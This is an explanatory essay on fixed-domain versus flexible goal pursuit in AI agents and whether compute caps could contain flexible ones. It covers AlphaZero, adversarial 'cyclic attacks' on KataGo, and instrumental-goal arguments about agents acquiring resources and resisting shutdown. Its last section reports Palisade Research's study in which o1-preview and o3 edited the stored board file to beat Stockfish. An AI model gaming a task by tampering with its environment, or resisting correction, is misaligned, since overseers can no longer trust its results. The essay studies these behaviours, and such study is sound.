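# Fixed-domain and flexible goal pursuit in AI agents, and whether the flexible kind needs large training compute

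## Two kinds of goal pursuit and the question about compute

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out in pursuit of a goal. A chess program is a simple agent that reads the position, compares the legal moves and plays towards checkmate. A language-model agent, a newer kind, is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) connected to tools such as a web browser, a command line and a folder of files. It works through a job by issuing a command, reading the result and issuing the next. Developers made substantial progress during 2025 on agents that finish longer jobs with less human oversight, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

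The best chess programs beat every human player, but they cannot teach a beginner or find out who the opponent is. They have no way to receive such a request, and no chess move would fulfil it. A language-model agent accepts both requests in plain English. If the task requires better chess than the model can play, the agent can download a chess program. If it needs an account or more computing power, it may be able to get those too, if its permissions (or a gap in them) allow it.

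An agent that can only move chess pieces is easy to contain. Some people hope that a legal limit on computing power could hold back more flexible agents without restricting chess programs. Whether that could work depends on where an agent's flexibility comes from and how much computation it takes to produce.

A *domain* is the set of situations and actions that an agent can perceive and affect, such as a chessboard and its legal moves. *Fixed-domain goal pursuit* is persistent optimization towards a goal by an agent whose competence and actions are limited to one domain. *Flexible goal pursuit* is an agent's ability to take on new goals, plan in unfamiliar domains and obtain resources that help it achieve its goals. An *open environment* is one whose possible states and actions nobody has listed in advance. The usual example is a computer with internet access. *Generality* is the breadth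 of tasks and domains in which a system performs well.

### How the agents learn, and what compute means

Most game-playing agents are trained with *reinforcement learning*, in which the agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned this way by playing against itself.

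A language model starts differently, with a general phase called *pretraining* in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. *Post-training* is everything that follows, including reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks such as repairing a program until its tests pass. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, credits the reinforcement-learning stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Kaplan also notes that pretraining loss, a measure of how well the raw model predicts text, does not depend on that later stage. Two models with equal loss could therefore differ greatly as agents.

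*Training compute* is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 FLOP. *Inference compute* is the arithmetic used to run the model afterwards. It rises with the number of copies running and the length of the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and many developers now use more of it to get better results from the same model. A *compute cap* is a legal limit on the compute used to train or run an AI system, and a cap that covers only training still allows inference compute to grow.

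### Fixed goals and fixed domains

Whether an agent's goal can change and whether it can act outside one domain are separate questions, though they are easily confused. An agent can have either property without the other.

| | Fixed domain | Open environment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | AlphaZero | An imagined paperclip maker |
| Changing goals | An agent in a simulated world | A language-model agent |

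AlphaZero's learning method was fairly general, since the same design learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). But each trained copy has only one goal, which is to win at the game it was trained on. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

The paperclip maker comes from a thought experiment associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, about a very capable machine whose only goal is to make more paperclips. Its goal is as fixed as AlphaZero's, but it operates in the whole economy, so it would have reason to buy steel, hire lawyers, acquire factories and resist being switched off. AlphaZero is harmless because it can only make moves on a board, since a fixed goal does not by itself limit what a system does.

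*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained to pursue changing goals inside a fixed domain. The domain is XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world of floors, walls and colored objects. Each goal uses "and" and "or" to combine simple relations, which are being near something, being on it, seeing it, holding it, or the negation of any of these. For example, a goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or else to be near the yellow one while seeing an opponent who is not holding it. At every step the agent receives its goal along with its view of the world. Its rule for choosing actions is called a *goal-conditioned policy* because it takes the goal as an input, which lets the same agent pursue different goals.

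In XLand, the layout, the other players and the goal vary, while the controls, the physics and the kinds of object stay the same. After training on 700,000 games, the agent could play Capture the Flag, which had never come up in training, and it scored some reward in every test level that a human could solve. Scoring some reward is a low standard, because the agent earns it at each time step at which the goal holds, so a brief success in a two-minute episode would count. Still, the agent did pursue goals it had never met, though only ones that can be expressed with XLand's vocabulary of relations, such as "near" and "holding", which cannot describe a goal like sending an email.

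Newer agents of this sort are harder to place in the table. *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that follows complex instructions across many 3D games, including games it did not train on. The team built it on Gemini, Google's language model, so it brings a language model's breadth to the games. XLand is the clearer example because its agent was not built on a language model.

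A language-model agent has no fixed goal or domain. The user types the goal, and the agent can work on anything the computer can reach. Chai and Railton (2025) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people still specify most of the goals of current AI agents, and that the agents' freedom lies in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans.

The term "fixed goal" is also ambiguous. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes an agent whose goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. That goal is fixed in the narrow sense that it never changes, but flexible in the broader sense that reward may come from winning a game today and solving a puzzle tomorrow. Whether someone can redirect the agent's behavior towards a new outcome without retraining it therefore matters more than whether its underlying goal stays the same.

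### Three abilities

Flexible goal pursuit combines three abilities, and a system can have one without the others.

*Taking on new goals* means that an operator can specify an outcome the agent did not train for, and the agent will change its behavior to bring that outcome about. The XLand agent can do this for goals that its small vocabulary can express.

*Planning in unfamiliar domains* means choosing a sequence of steps that works in surroundings the agent did not train in. This requires some kind of *world model*, which is internal information the agent uses to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions. A chess program gets an exact one from the rules of the game, which determine what each move does to the board. Nobody can give an agent such rules for an unfamiliar company's computer network, so it has to work them out or apply what it knows about other networks.

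*Obtaining instrumental resources* means getting things that help with a goal, such as money, access or computing power. An *instrumental goal* is one pursued because it helps to reach another goal. Capturing a queen in chess is an instrumental goal, but the captured queen is worth nothing once the game is over, whereas money and passwords stay useful from one goal to the next. That is why this ability worries people most. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) adopts Bostrom's thesis that some instrumental goals, including self-preservation and acquiring resources, would help with a wide range of final goals. Ngo adds the often overlooked restriction that the thesis points to danger only from agents whose final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from these instrumental goals, and which pursue them even when that leads to extreme outcomes.

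### How others have drawn the distinction

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents on four scales that each run from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the power to change the environment, with more weight for physical surroundings than for simulated ones. Goal complexity runs from a single direct aim up to many sub-goals that the agent must balance and put in order, and at the top to goals that the agent generates itself. Generality runs from a single game to the entire range of human cognitive tasks. Their ratings for four systems are these:

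| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The scores are judgments, and both language models are now old, but the pattern is still informative. AlphaGo and the Claude agent get the same score for autonomy, so autonomy cannot be what separates fixed-domain from flexible goal pursuit. The self-driving car matches the Claude agent on goal complexity with less generality, which suggests that an agent can pursue many sub-goals without being general. ChatGPT-3.5 is as general as the Claude agent but can do far less. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same model's profile may vary greatly with its tools and environment.

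They also propose a practical way to estimate goal complexity by comparing the tasks an agent completes with the effort those tasks take people. A *time horizon* is one such measure. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. None of the four scales directly covers acquiring resources. Efficacy comes closest, but it describes the power an agent has, and an agent that gathers resources changes its own efficacy score.

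Ngo looks at what goes on inside the agent. The report lists six traits of goal-directed cognition, each a matter of degree:

- self-awareness, in the sense of understanding that one is part of the world and affects it
- planning, including long plans
- consequentialism, meaning that the agent picks plans by the value of their outcomes
- scale, or sensitivity to effects that are distant in space and time
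- coherence, so that the whole system works towards the one plan it judges best
- flexibility in changing plans as circumstances change

AlphaZero would presumably score well on planning and consequentialism, if board positions are the only consequences counted, and close to zero on self-awareness and scale. The list concerns goals an agent already has and leaves out how easily it can be given new ones. Ngo covers that ability in a separate distinction between two routes to capable AI. On the task-based route, developers optimize a system for each task. On the generalization-based route, a system learns from broad experience and then handles new tasks with little or no training on them. Ngo expects the second route to matter most for jobs such as running a company, where nobody can supply thousands of practice runs.

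The oldest of the three accounts is also the most exact. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment in the set E of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

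In their worked examples, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low because it earns a great deal of reward in one fairly complex environment and very little anywhere else. They compare it with a trivial learner that keeps a table of which action has paid off after which observation, then takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. This learner scores higher because it picks up simple regularities in almost every environment. The ranking depends heavily on the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance over a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity behind the weighting, and without that weighting Deep Blue would not necessarily score lower than the table-keeper. No one can calculate the score exactly either, since K is uncomputable.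 The score is still useful as a definition of breadth, and it shows that an agent can have a weak form of breadth with almost no compute.

### The argument under test

The case for controlling flexible agents through compute depends on two claims. The first, the *generality link*, is that flexible goal pursuit needs generality, because an agent cannot plan in unfamiliar surroundings, or see which resources would help, unless it is competent across many domains. The second, the *compute link*, is that generality needs large training compute. If both are true, a cap on training compute, set at the right level, would rule out agents that improvise on the open internet but still allow chess programs and other specialized systems.

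If the generality link fails, a system trained on little besides computer networks might accept new goals, navigate unfamiliar networks, and collect passwords and processing power, while being useless at law or poetry. Its training compute could be well below a cap. This is the difficult case for the argument because networks are both a narrow subject and an open environment.

If the compute link fails, developers could build general systems under the cap by using better algorithms, more effective post-training or more inference compute. The link can also hold at one date and fail later, because the amount of training compute a general agent needs can change. A cap that rules out every general agent this year may allow some once training becomes more efficient, and it would then have to be lowered to keep its effect.

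Even if both links hold, a cap would stop more than the flexible agents it targets. Ngo argues that high intelligence alone does not produce agency, which has to develop through training that selects for it. A language model might answer questions that no human can answer and still have none of the six traits. A cap that stops flexible agents by stopping generality would stop that model too. In the same report, Ngo also gives the counterargument that the need to act in an open-ended world pushed humans towards general intelligence, and that developers may find it hard to train for intellectual work without also producing goal-directedness.

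The rival view is that goal pursuit needs little compute and that training compute mainly adds knowledge. Chai and Railton give the best evidence for the first claim. A sponge larva, which has only the precursor of a nervous system, swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to anchor on a reef. A robot vacuum cleaner maps a room and starts itself when dust builds up. Chai and Railton count both as low-grade agents. Evidence for the second claim comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), where Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, writes that the various techniques in modern AI are mostly "*harnessing*" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

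Pachocki's remark is also consistent with the compute link, since training a predictor on that much data takes a lot of compute. The two views differ on what happens after that training. If turning a knowledgeable model into an agent is a small extra step, anyone with a copy of an existing model can take it, and a cap on new training does little to prevent that.

Nobody disputes that fixed-domain goal pursuit needs little compute, so the larva and the vacuum cleaner do not settle whether flexible goal pursuit needs a lot. Chai and Railton themselves say that the more an agent's responses are wired in, the less it can adapt its goals and actions to changing circumstances. The rival view needs evidence about the step from fixed-domain to flexible goal pursuit. It implies that a small agent that knows a domain well should take on new goals and gather resources there about as readily as a large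 one, and that telling it the missing facts should fix most of its failures elsewhere. If the generality link is right, the small agent will keep failing even after it has been told those facts.

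## AlphaZero: expert play that stays on the board

A trained copy of AlphaZero plays chess better than any person and can do nothing else. Both facts come from the program's design, and it would still be limited to chess however strong its play became.

### How it picks a move

AlphaZero's judgement of a position comes from a neural network, which is a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers. The network takes in a position and puts out two things. One is a probability for each possible move, which serves as a first guess about where to look. The other is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* writes this as

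$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

where s is the position, θ the adjustable numbers, **p** the list of move probabilities and v the estimated result.

The network's first guesses are often wrong, so AlphaZero checks them by looking ahead. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations by simulating one line of play at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and works down the tree, favoring moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and AlphaZero includes that value in the running average for every move on the path. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. By the end of a search, good moves have collected many more visits than bad ones, and in match play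 AlphaZero makes the most visited move.

AlphaZero searched selectively, examining about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional program that had won the 2016 computer championship.

The network learns from games that AlphaZero plays against itself, starting from random numbers and random moves. Each finished game supplies the result, z, and for each position the search's preferences among the moves, π. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the quantity

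$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result, the second is large when its first guess at a move differed from the search's choice, and the third keeps the numbers in θ small. The method works because searching with a network usually gives better moves than the network's first guess. The network therefore has a slightly better player to imitate, and as it improves, so does the search. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was rated above Stockfish. After nine hours and 44 million training games, it played a 100-game match against Stockfish, winning 28 games and drawing the rest.

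### Where the domain is fixed

The boundary of AlphaZero's domain runs through its inputs, its moves and its reward.

In chess, AlphaZero's input is a stack of 119 eight-by-eight grids. Most mark where each type of piece stands in the current position and the previous seven. The others record repetitions, whose turn it is, which castling moves remain legal, and two move counts. None of the grids can represent the opponent's name or the fact that the program runs on a computer.

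AlphaZero's output covers 4,672 possible moves, 73 for each of the 64 squares a piece can start from: 56 along the lines a queen can take, eight knight jumps, and nine for promoting a pawn to something other than a queen. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the others. A language model that plays chess through a command line might edit the file that stores the position, but none of AlphaZero's outputs does anything like that.

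AlphaZero's world model is the rules of the game, which the programmers supplied. Its search uses them to compute the position after each move and to detect when a game has ended.

AlphaZero's reward is the result of the game. Nothing away from the board affects it, so training can favor only better moves.

Because these parts differ from game to game, DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each. The shogi network takes 362 nine-by-nine grids as input and has 11,259 possible moves. The Go network has 362 moves, one for each point on the board and one for passing. A chess position has the wrong shape to go into either network. More self-play would not help, since it changes the numbers inside the network but not the format of its inputs and outputs.

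### What the training cost

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI systems, lists AlphaZero's training compute as 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP. It lists GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By these figures, training GPT-4 took about 190,000 times as much compute as training AlphaZero.

The AlphaZero figure probably leaves out most of the training computation. DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs (Google's own AI chips) to play the training games and 64 second-generation TPUs to adjust the network. According to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, the group often multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they achieve in practice, typically 30 to 50%. Google rated the second-generation TPU at 180 trillion operations a second. Running 64 of them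 for nine hours at 30% of that speed gives 1.1 × 10^20 operations, which matches the listed figure. The estimate therefore appears to count the computation used to adjust the network but not the computation used to play the games.

Playing the games took far more compute than training on them. Training used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions. By Epoch's rule of thumb, learning from a position takes three times as much compute as evaluating it, so training was equivalent to 8.6 billion evaluations. If a game lasts 100 moves, counting both players, then 44 million games at 800 simulations a move took about 3.5 trillion evaluations, roughly 400 times as many. Scaling up Epoch's figure accordingly gives around 4 × 10^22 FLOP. This calculation is rough, but the gap is too wide to be an ordinary estimating error, since the margins Epoch gives for its estimates range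 from a factor of 3 to a factor of 31.

Even the higher figure is about 1/2,000 of 10^26 FLOP, the level Kaplan says most Claude models of 2026 fall below. A compute cap aimed at models of that size would not restrict AlphaZero.

### What a change of rules requires

DeepMind has also retrained AlphaZero on altered forms of chess, though its purpose was to find small rule changes that would make the game livelier, since so many professional games end in draws. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) tests nine changes that keep the board and the starting position. The team, which included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, trained AlphaZero from scratch for each change, using the same settings throughout and a million steps with batches of 4,096 positions. Each trained version then played itself 10,000 times at one second a move and 1,000 times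 at one minute a move.

| Rule set | What changes | White's score at one minute a move |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Nothing | 50.8% |
| No castling | Players may never castle | 51.3% |
| No castling for 10 moves | Players may castle only after move 10 | 50.4% |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never move two squares | 50.3% |
| Stalemate wins | Forcing stalemate wins the game | 51.1% |
| Torpedo | Pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 54.0% |
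| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may also move two squares from the third rank | 50.9% |
| Pawn-back | Pawns may step backwards | 50.1% |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may step sideways | 50.5% |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | 50.8% |

Most of the scores are close to the score for ordinary chess, with Torpedo the clear exception. But the copies learned different games. They used the newly legal moves in a large share of their games and valued the pieces differently from one variant to another. Their strength is harder to assess because there were no strong programs or players to compare them with. Tomašev and colleagues assumed that all the copies were about equally strong and relied on Kramnik to judge the quality of the play.

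The study never tested the classical copy on a variant, so the retraining doesn't show how badly that copy would have played. Its performance would surely differ between variants. In chess without castling, every legal move is also legal in ordinary chess. Once someone changed the rules used by the search, the old network could play immediately, perhaps quite well, although it would misjudge positions where its evaluation assumed later castling. Pawns that can move sideways would be a bigger problem. The output format can represent the move, because a queen can step sideways, but the old network was never trained to rate such a move for a pawn.

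In every case, though, a person has to rewrite the rules, because AlphaZero has no input for being told a new rule. Human players need only a sentence of explanation. Grandmasters Luke McShane and Gawain Jones played a no-castling match in London in December 2019, before the game had any body of theory.

The learning procedure hardly had to change, since the same settings worked for all nine variants and the researchers had to supply only the new rules. Tomašev and colleagues note that a later extension of AlphaZero maintained its standard at chess without an exact simulator of the game and also learned Atari video games. So "AlphaZero" can mean a method that learns many games or a trained copy that plays one of them, and anyone arguing about its limits has to specify which.

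### Gaps in its competence on the board

An agent may be good at only part of its domain, which covers everything it can perceive and affect. The best evidence comes from Go, where players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by self-play and picks its moves with tree search, as AlphaZero does. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that beats KataGo by luring it into building a chain of stones that closes into a ring, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo tends to rate the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

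The researchers found this "cyclic attack" by training a second program only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, whose network the second program could consult on any position. The second program won 97% of its games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations (or "visits") per move, although 64 are enough for superhuman play. It could still win at 10 million visits. The attacking program plays Go poorly, and amateurs beat it. One of the researchers learned the attack and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

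KataGo's developer then began to train it on such positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defense and two others by training new attackers against each.

Since December 2022, a small fraction of KataGo's self-play games, first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, had started from positions based on the attack. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But when the researchers trained the attacker further, its win rate climbed from zero back to 92%, using 8% of the compute that had gone into the defense. Against KataGo's network of May 2024, a new attacker won 56% of games at 65,536 visits a move, using only a slight variation on the old ring. Another attacker used a quite different method, making KataGo give away two stones for nothing in a position where the rule against repeating positions then kept it from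 recapturing.

The second defense had nine rounds of training. In each round, the defender trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained until it could beat the new defender or had used up its compute budget. The last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits and used 26% as much training compute as the defender.

For the third defense, the team changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighboring patches. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might evaluate the safety of stones with a local rule that fails on large rings. The team therefore trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which lacks that local bias. The program beat professionals in two games out of three but lost 78% of its games to a cyclic attacker.

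The defenses did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the arms-race defender in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096. More search also helped KataGo. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that one attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo's search increased from 4,096 visits to 65,536. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a much larger collection of attacks might close the gap entirely. They also suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability, because a program that only plays itself may never see the positions an unusual opponent would create.

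None of these tests used AlphaZero itself, but they count against the view that supplying missing facts would repair most of a narrow agent's failures in new situations. KataGo already has the exact rules of Go, and one of its inputs marks moves forbidden by the repetition rule, yet it still falls into the trap that depends on that rule. Its weakness lies in how the network evaluates unfamiliar positions, which only training changes. KataGo has no way to take in the short explanation that can teach a beginner to defend against the ring.

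### Jebari and Lundborg's argument

The explanation for AlphaZero's narrowness has so far been about engineering, but Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argue that a deeper reason lies in what an agent can come to want. In *Artificial Superintelligence and Its Limits*, they try to refute a scenario they find in Bostrom's work, in which a specialized AI keeps improving and eventually becomes a general agent by itself.

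Jebari and Lundborg start from the belief-desire model, a standard account of action in philosophy. In this model, an agent acts because it has beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be. A common metaphor treats beliefs as a map and desires as destinations, and a better map does not add a destination. Jebari and Lundborg are willing to ascribe beliefs and desires to any system whose behavior this helps to predict, including thermostats, without assuming that the system feels anything.

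Desires differ in what has been called *productivity*, the extent to which a desire can direct behavior in diverse situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive. Together with the belief that there is salad nearby, it yields a desire to eat the salad, and in other places it yields other desires. AlphaZero's desire to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position can only yield desires about the board. By contrast, an agent that desired to win chess matches, and knew enough about the world, would try to persuade people to play against it.

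The central step in the argument is that an agent's new desires must come from its old ones. Observation can confirm or correct a belief, as when someone looks out of the window to see whether it is raining, but it cannot make anyone want rain unless they already want something that rain would bring. A further premise is that a derived desire is never more productive than its source. AlphaZero can derive the desire to push a particular pawn from the desire for a winning position, but it could never derive the desire to win from the desire to push the pawn. If this is right, an agent that starts with unproductive desires will remain specialized however intelligent it becomes.

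The agent in the persuasion example differs from AlphaZero in more than its wider desire. It also has beliefs about people and some means of talking to them. If AlphaZero had the wider desire but the same 4,672 outputs, it would persuade nobody. Both desires would lead to the same moves, so its play could not reveal which one it had. This is awkward for an account that ascribes desires in order to predict behavior. AlphaZero's inputs and outputs already explain why it stays on the board, and the narrow desire adds little.

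Jebari and Lundborg themselves consider a more troubling machine, *Iron Ore AI*, whose goal is to produce pig iron from iron ore. It begins with few beliefs and little intelligence, so its makers take it for a specialized tool, but its goal is productive. As the machine grows more intelligent, it learns that there is ore under towns, that clearing the towns would be the best way to reach it, and that the residents would object, so it plans to stop them from interfering. The central argument doesn't rule this out, because the machine had the wide desire from the start.

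They answer that nobody is likely to build such a machine by accident. In their view, people too easily read broad goals into machines that have very specific ones, and only someone who wanted a general agent would make an Iron Ore AI. They do not claim to have made the full case for this. This was more reassuring in 2020 than it is now, because many companies have since set out to build general agents.

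Another objection is that AlphaZero may stay narrow because it operates inside a model of a game, while a machine that acts in the real world could widen its goals as it learns. For example, a robot lawn mower might find that sticks jam its blades and come to want the tree removed. Jebari and Lundborg reply that a real household robot doesn't have a desire as broad as wanting a tidy lawn or a clean floor. A robot vacuum cleaner follows instructions closer to "change direction after hitting something".

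They make a similar argument about a simple video game in which a character must save sheep and avoid a wolf. They think the program has learned a sequence of button presses that raises its score, not how to preserve itself, and that it would not avoid a different predator. That may well be true of a program trained on one maze, but the XLand agent, trained on a wide variety of games, did pursue goals that were new to it. How far a learned behavior carries over seems to depend a lot on how varied the training was, and the belief-desire argument doesn't account for that.

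### Ngo's reply

Ngo, who had drawn up the six traits of goal-directed cognition, published a reply soon after the article appeared. Part of it concerns the article's quotation of Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which has the agent achieving "its goals" where the original has "goals". The extra word lets Jebari and Lundborg call AlphaZero superintelligent with respect to its own narrow goal. Under the original definition, a system has to achieve a great many different goals, so a specialized agent cannot score highly.

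Ngo also considers whether they might be proposing a new concept, intelligence relative to a given set of desires. But some goals are trivially easy, so a rock with the goal of behaving like a rock would be superintelligent. Requiring the agent to outperform humans does not help, because humans are much worse than rocks at doing nothing. These objections count against the label "superintelligent" but do not address the claim about where desires come from. Ngo agrees that agency and intelligence need to be separated.

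Ngo then questions whether a thermostat or a vacuum cleaner has desires at all, since we can just say that someone designed it to control the temperature or clean the floor, and talk of "unproductive desires" adds nothing. Ngo regards the disagreement as mainly about words.

The more serious disagreement is over how desires arise, and where the first one came from if every desire must come from an earlier one. Ngo argues that Jebari and Lundborg conflate two processes. An agent can reason from a goal to a means, which then becomes an instrumental goal, but something can also modify the agent. For example, a network that will learn the strategy game StarCraft starts with random numbers and no goals. During training, an *optimizer*, the procedure that adjusts those numbers, turns it into a system that tries to win, without any earlier desire in the network producing that one.

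Researchers describe this either as an agent (the network) changed by a separate optimizer, or as a single agent that contains both. Under either description, the agent starts without general agency and might acquire it during training if the training environment is complex enough. Jebari and Lundborg think it is impossible for general agency to emerge spontaneously inside a narrow agent, and unlikely that developers would create it without realizing it. Ngo thinks the difference between these two cases only reflects where one draws the agent's boundary.

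Ngo anticipates that they could call a random network together with an optimizer a general agent already, since the optimizer can improve the network in all sorts of circumstances. But then they would have nothing left to argue against, because Bostrom's own example of spontaneous emergence is an evolutionary search, which is also an optimizer. Ngo would not call either one a general agent, because both are blind processes that can give rise to one.

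The reply overstates the problem for Jebari and Lundborg, who allow that a desire can come from an outside influence. They give human programmers and natural selection as examples, and describe selection pressure as a kind of programmer. An optimizer fits that description well. If the optimizer counts as outside the agent, their conclusion is correct but covers only a finished policy, a network whose weights no longer change. If it counts as part of the agent, the conclusion is false as a general claim, because training regularly gives systems goals they did not have before.

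AlphaZero stays narrow on either reading. However long it trained, it would be rewarded only for results at chess, which falls well short of the complex environment that Ngo's argument needs. To make it broader, developers would have to give it new inputs and outputs and a different reward, then train it again. Developers routinely make changes like these. A language model's pretraining objective looks almost as narrow as AlphaZero's, but post-training still makes the model into an agent that takes its goals from its users.

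## Language models told to win at chess on an open computer

In early 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research told language models to win at chess, much the same goal as AlphaZero's, on a computer where they could also run commands. Some of the models tried to win by changing the game instead of playing it. Researchers call this *specification gaming*, which means meeting the literal terms of a task in a way that the person who set it did not intend.

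### What Palisade did

*Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025) is mainly about reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Palisade Research expected these models to be more likely than earlier ones to pursue a goal relentlessly, bypassing obstacles even when people would prefer they didn't. The obstacle here was Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for any of the models to beat fairly.

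The researchers told the models to win against a powerful chess engine. The models always played Black, according to Klein's *Sign Of Real Intelligence*, and entered their moves by running commands, so they needed some access to the computer. The researchers could also read a "scratchpad" where the models wrote down their thoughts. Time, which had early access to the study, reports that Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each of seven models between January 10 and February 13, 2025.

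| Model | Tried to win by changing the game, without a hint | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 37% of trials | 6% of trials |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 11% | 0 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 0 | 0 |

In one game it was losing, o1-preview wrote that its task was to beat a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the file that stored the piece positions to give itself a dominant position, and the engine resigned. Palisade also describes attempts to disable the opponent, and *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that some models used Stockfish itself to help them win. Only about one in six of o1-preview's attempts worked.

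Palisade later repeated the test with o3, a newer OpenAI model. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, gives the figures from the August 2025 revision of Palisade's paper. o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won by normal play. The revised tampering rate for o1-preview is 36% of 123 runs.

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told Time to treat these rates as approximate, because developers alter their models without telling users. In preliminary tests, which Palisade left out of the results, o1-preview had tampered more often. Dmitrii Volkov, who led the study, suspects that the rate dropped because OpenAI had tightened the model's guardrails, which might also explain the zero rates for o1 and o3-mini. Volkov thinks the study underestimates R1's success, because heavy demand made the service unstable and kept the researchers from giving the model as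 much time to think.

### The interface and what the model knows

o1-preview's goal was as narrow as AlphaZero's. According to Jebari and Lundborg, AlphaZero wants only a winning position on a digital board. Editing the file that stores the position produces one. A desire they would call unproductive was therefore enough to lead a model to do something other than make chess moves.

AlphaZero's reward does not rule out tampering either, but its interface prevents it. A model that can run commands has no such limit unless someone states it in the instructions or trains the model to respect it.

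Tampering on purpose requires more than access to commands. It also requires knowing that programs keep their data somewhere, that the data can change, and that an engine may resign a hopeless position. Language models learn such things from text about computers. AlphaZero's network has learned only from chess positions, so if someone connected its outputs to a command line, it could not identify which commands affected the game. The Decoder reports that in Palisade's early results, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 tried to tamper only after the researchers suggested it, while Llama 3.3, Qwen and o1-mini gave confused answers and could not produce a proper strategy even for playing chess.

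An agent's domain therefore depends on its knowledge as well as its interface. Being able to change a file does not help a model win if it cannot connect the file with the game. Even a model that sees how to use the file may not do so. OpenAI's o1 never tried to win this way, though it is more capable than o1-preview.

This is only weak evidence for the generality link. Tampering required only some knowledge of chess and a working knowledge of computers, so a model trained almost entirely on software might be able to do it. Palisade did not vary training compute, so the experiment can't show how much such a model would need.

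### Objections to the experiment

The most common objection is that the instructions invited the behavior. A person given free use of a computer and told to beat an unbeatable engine might reasonably treat the task as a puzzle. It is also normal for a programmer to edit a game file to see how an engine handles a lost position. Editing the file is cheating only if the goal is to play chess or measure chess ability, and Palisade did not state that goal in its instructions.

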